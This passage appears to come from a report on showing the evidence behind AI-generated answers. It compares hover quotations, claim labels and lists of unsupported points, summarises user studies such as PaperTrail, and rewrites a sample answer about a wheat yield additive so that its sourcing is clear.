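| Quotation on demand | hover or click, then read a sentence or two | missing a limitation a few lines further on |
| Label on each claim | learn a few labels | taking "quoted" to mean "true", or ignoring labels that are everywhere |
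| Separate list of unsupported points | read a short list | missing the list, or taking "not found" to mean "false" |

Checking a claim takes readers much less effort when they can bring up a quotation on demand than when they have to follow a link. In Slobodkin and colleagues' test, short cited passages cut checking time roughly in half, which lowers what Rasheed and colleagues call audit effort. In the study of chatbot references, hovering was also more common than clicking, so a passage that appears on hover will probably reach more readers than one behind a link. But readers who don't hover won't see the passage, so the status of an important claim has to be in the sentence itself.

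A separate list at the end keeps the main text readable, but the farmer may read "gains that last for years" in the first paragraph and never reach the list. Models, like people, can also mistake "not found" for "false". The EBU's report describes an answer in which Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he hadn't.

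*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) points out that few studies have compared such displays directly. The test closest to a claim record is *PaperTrail* (2026), whose interface shows the claims in an answer about scientific papers next to their evidence. Each of the 26 participants used both this interface and an ordinary one. They trusted the model less with PaperTrail (Cohen's d = 0.44, a medium effect, p = 0.015), but their reliance on its output (p = 0.313) and their confidence (p = 0.525) did not change significantly.

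With so few people, the test could easily have missed a moderate change in behaviour. Participants were also short of time, and several edited little. The result is still a reason not to judge a display by trust ratings, since lower trust is an improvement only if readers trust the unsupported claims less. The 33 readers who compared the gate's reports with ordinary summaries also gave trust ratings, which don't show whether they could pick out a bad claim. A developer can test that directly by planting a few unsupported claims and counting how many readers act on them, and how many good claims they reject.

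### The wheat answer as the farmer should see it

> One trial of 40 plots suggests that the additive raises wheat yields by about 4% [1], but a test on sandy soil found no gain [3]. The gain may depend on the soil (inferred from [1] and [3]; the trial doesn't report its soil type). The sources found don't cover later seasons, so they can't show whether the gain lasts.

If the farmer hovers over a number, he sees the passage and anything that affects its weight:

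- **[1] Trial:** "The 40 plots suggest a gain of 4.1%." A trade magazine [2] repeats this figure and isn't a second source.
- **[3] Field test:** "On sandy soil, treated and untreated plots gave equal yields."

The visible text has about 55 words instead of 16, and most of the additions could change his decision. Replacing "studies" with "one trial" makes a label about independence unnecessary. The disagreement is in the first sentence, where he can't miss it. The text omits the "may" that an agent added to note A, because the trial's own word, "suggests", already expresses the doubt. Only the missing evidence and the inference need their own notes, so he doesn't have to find them among a dozen other warnings.
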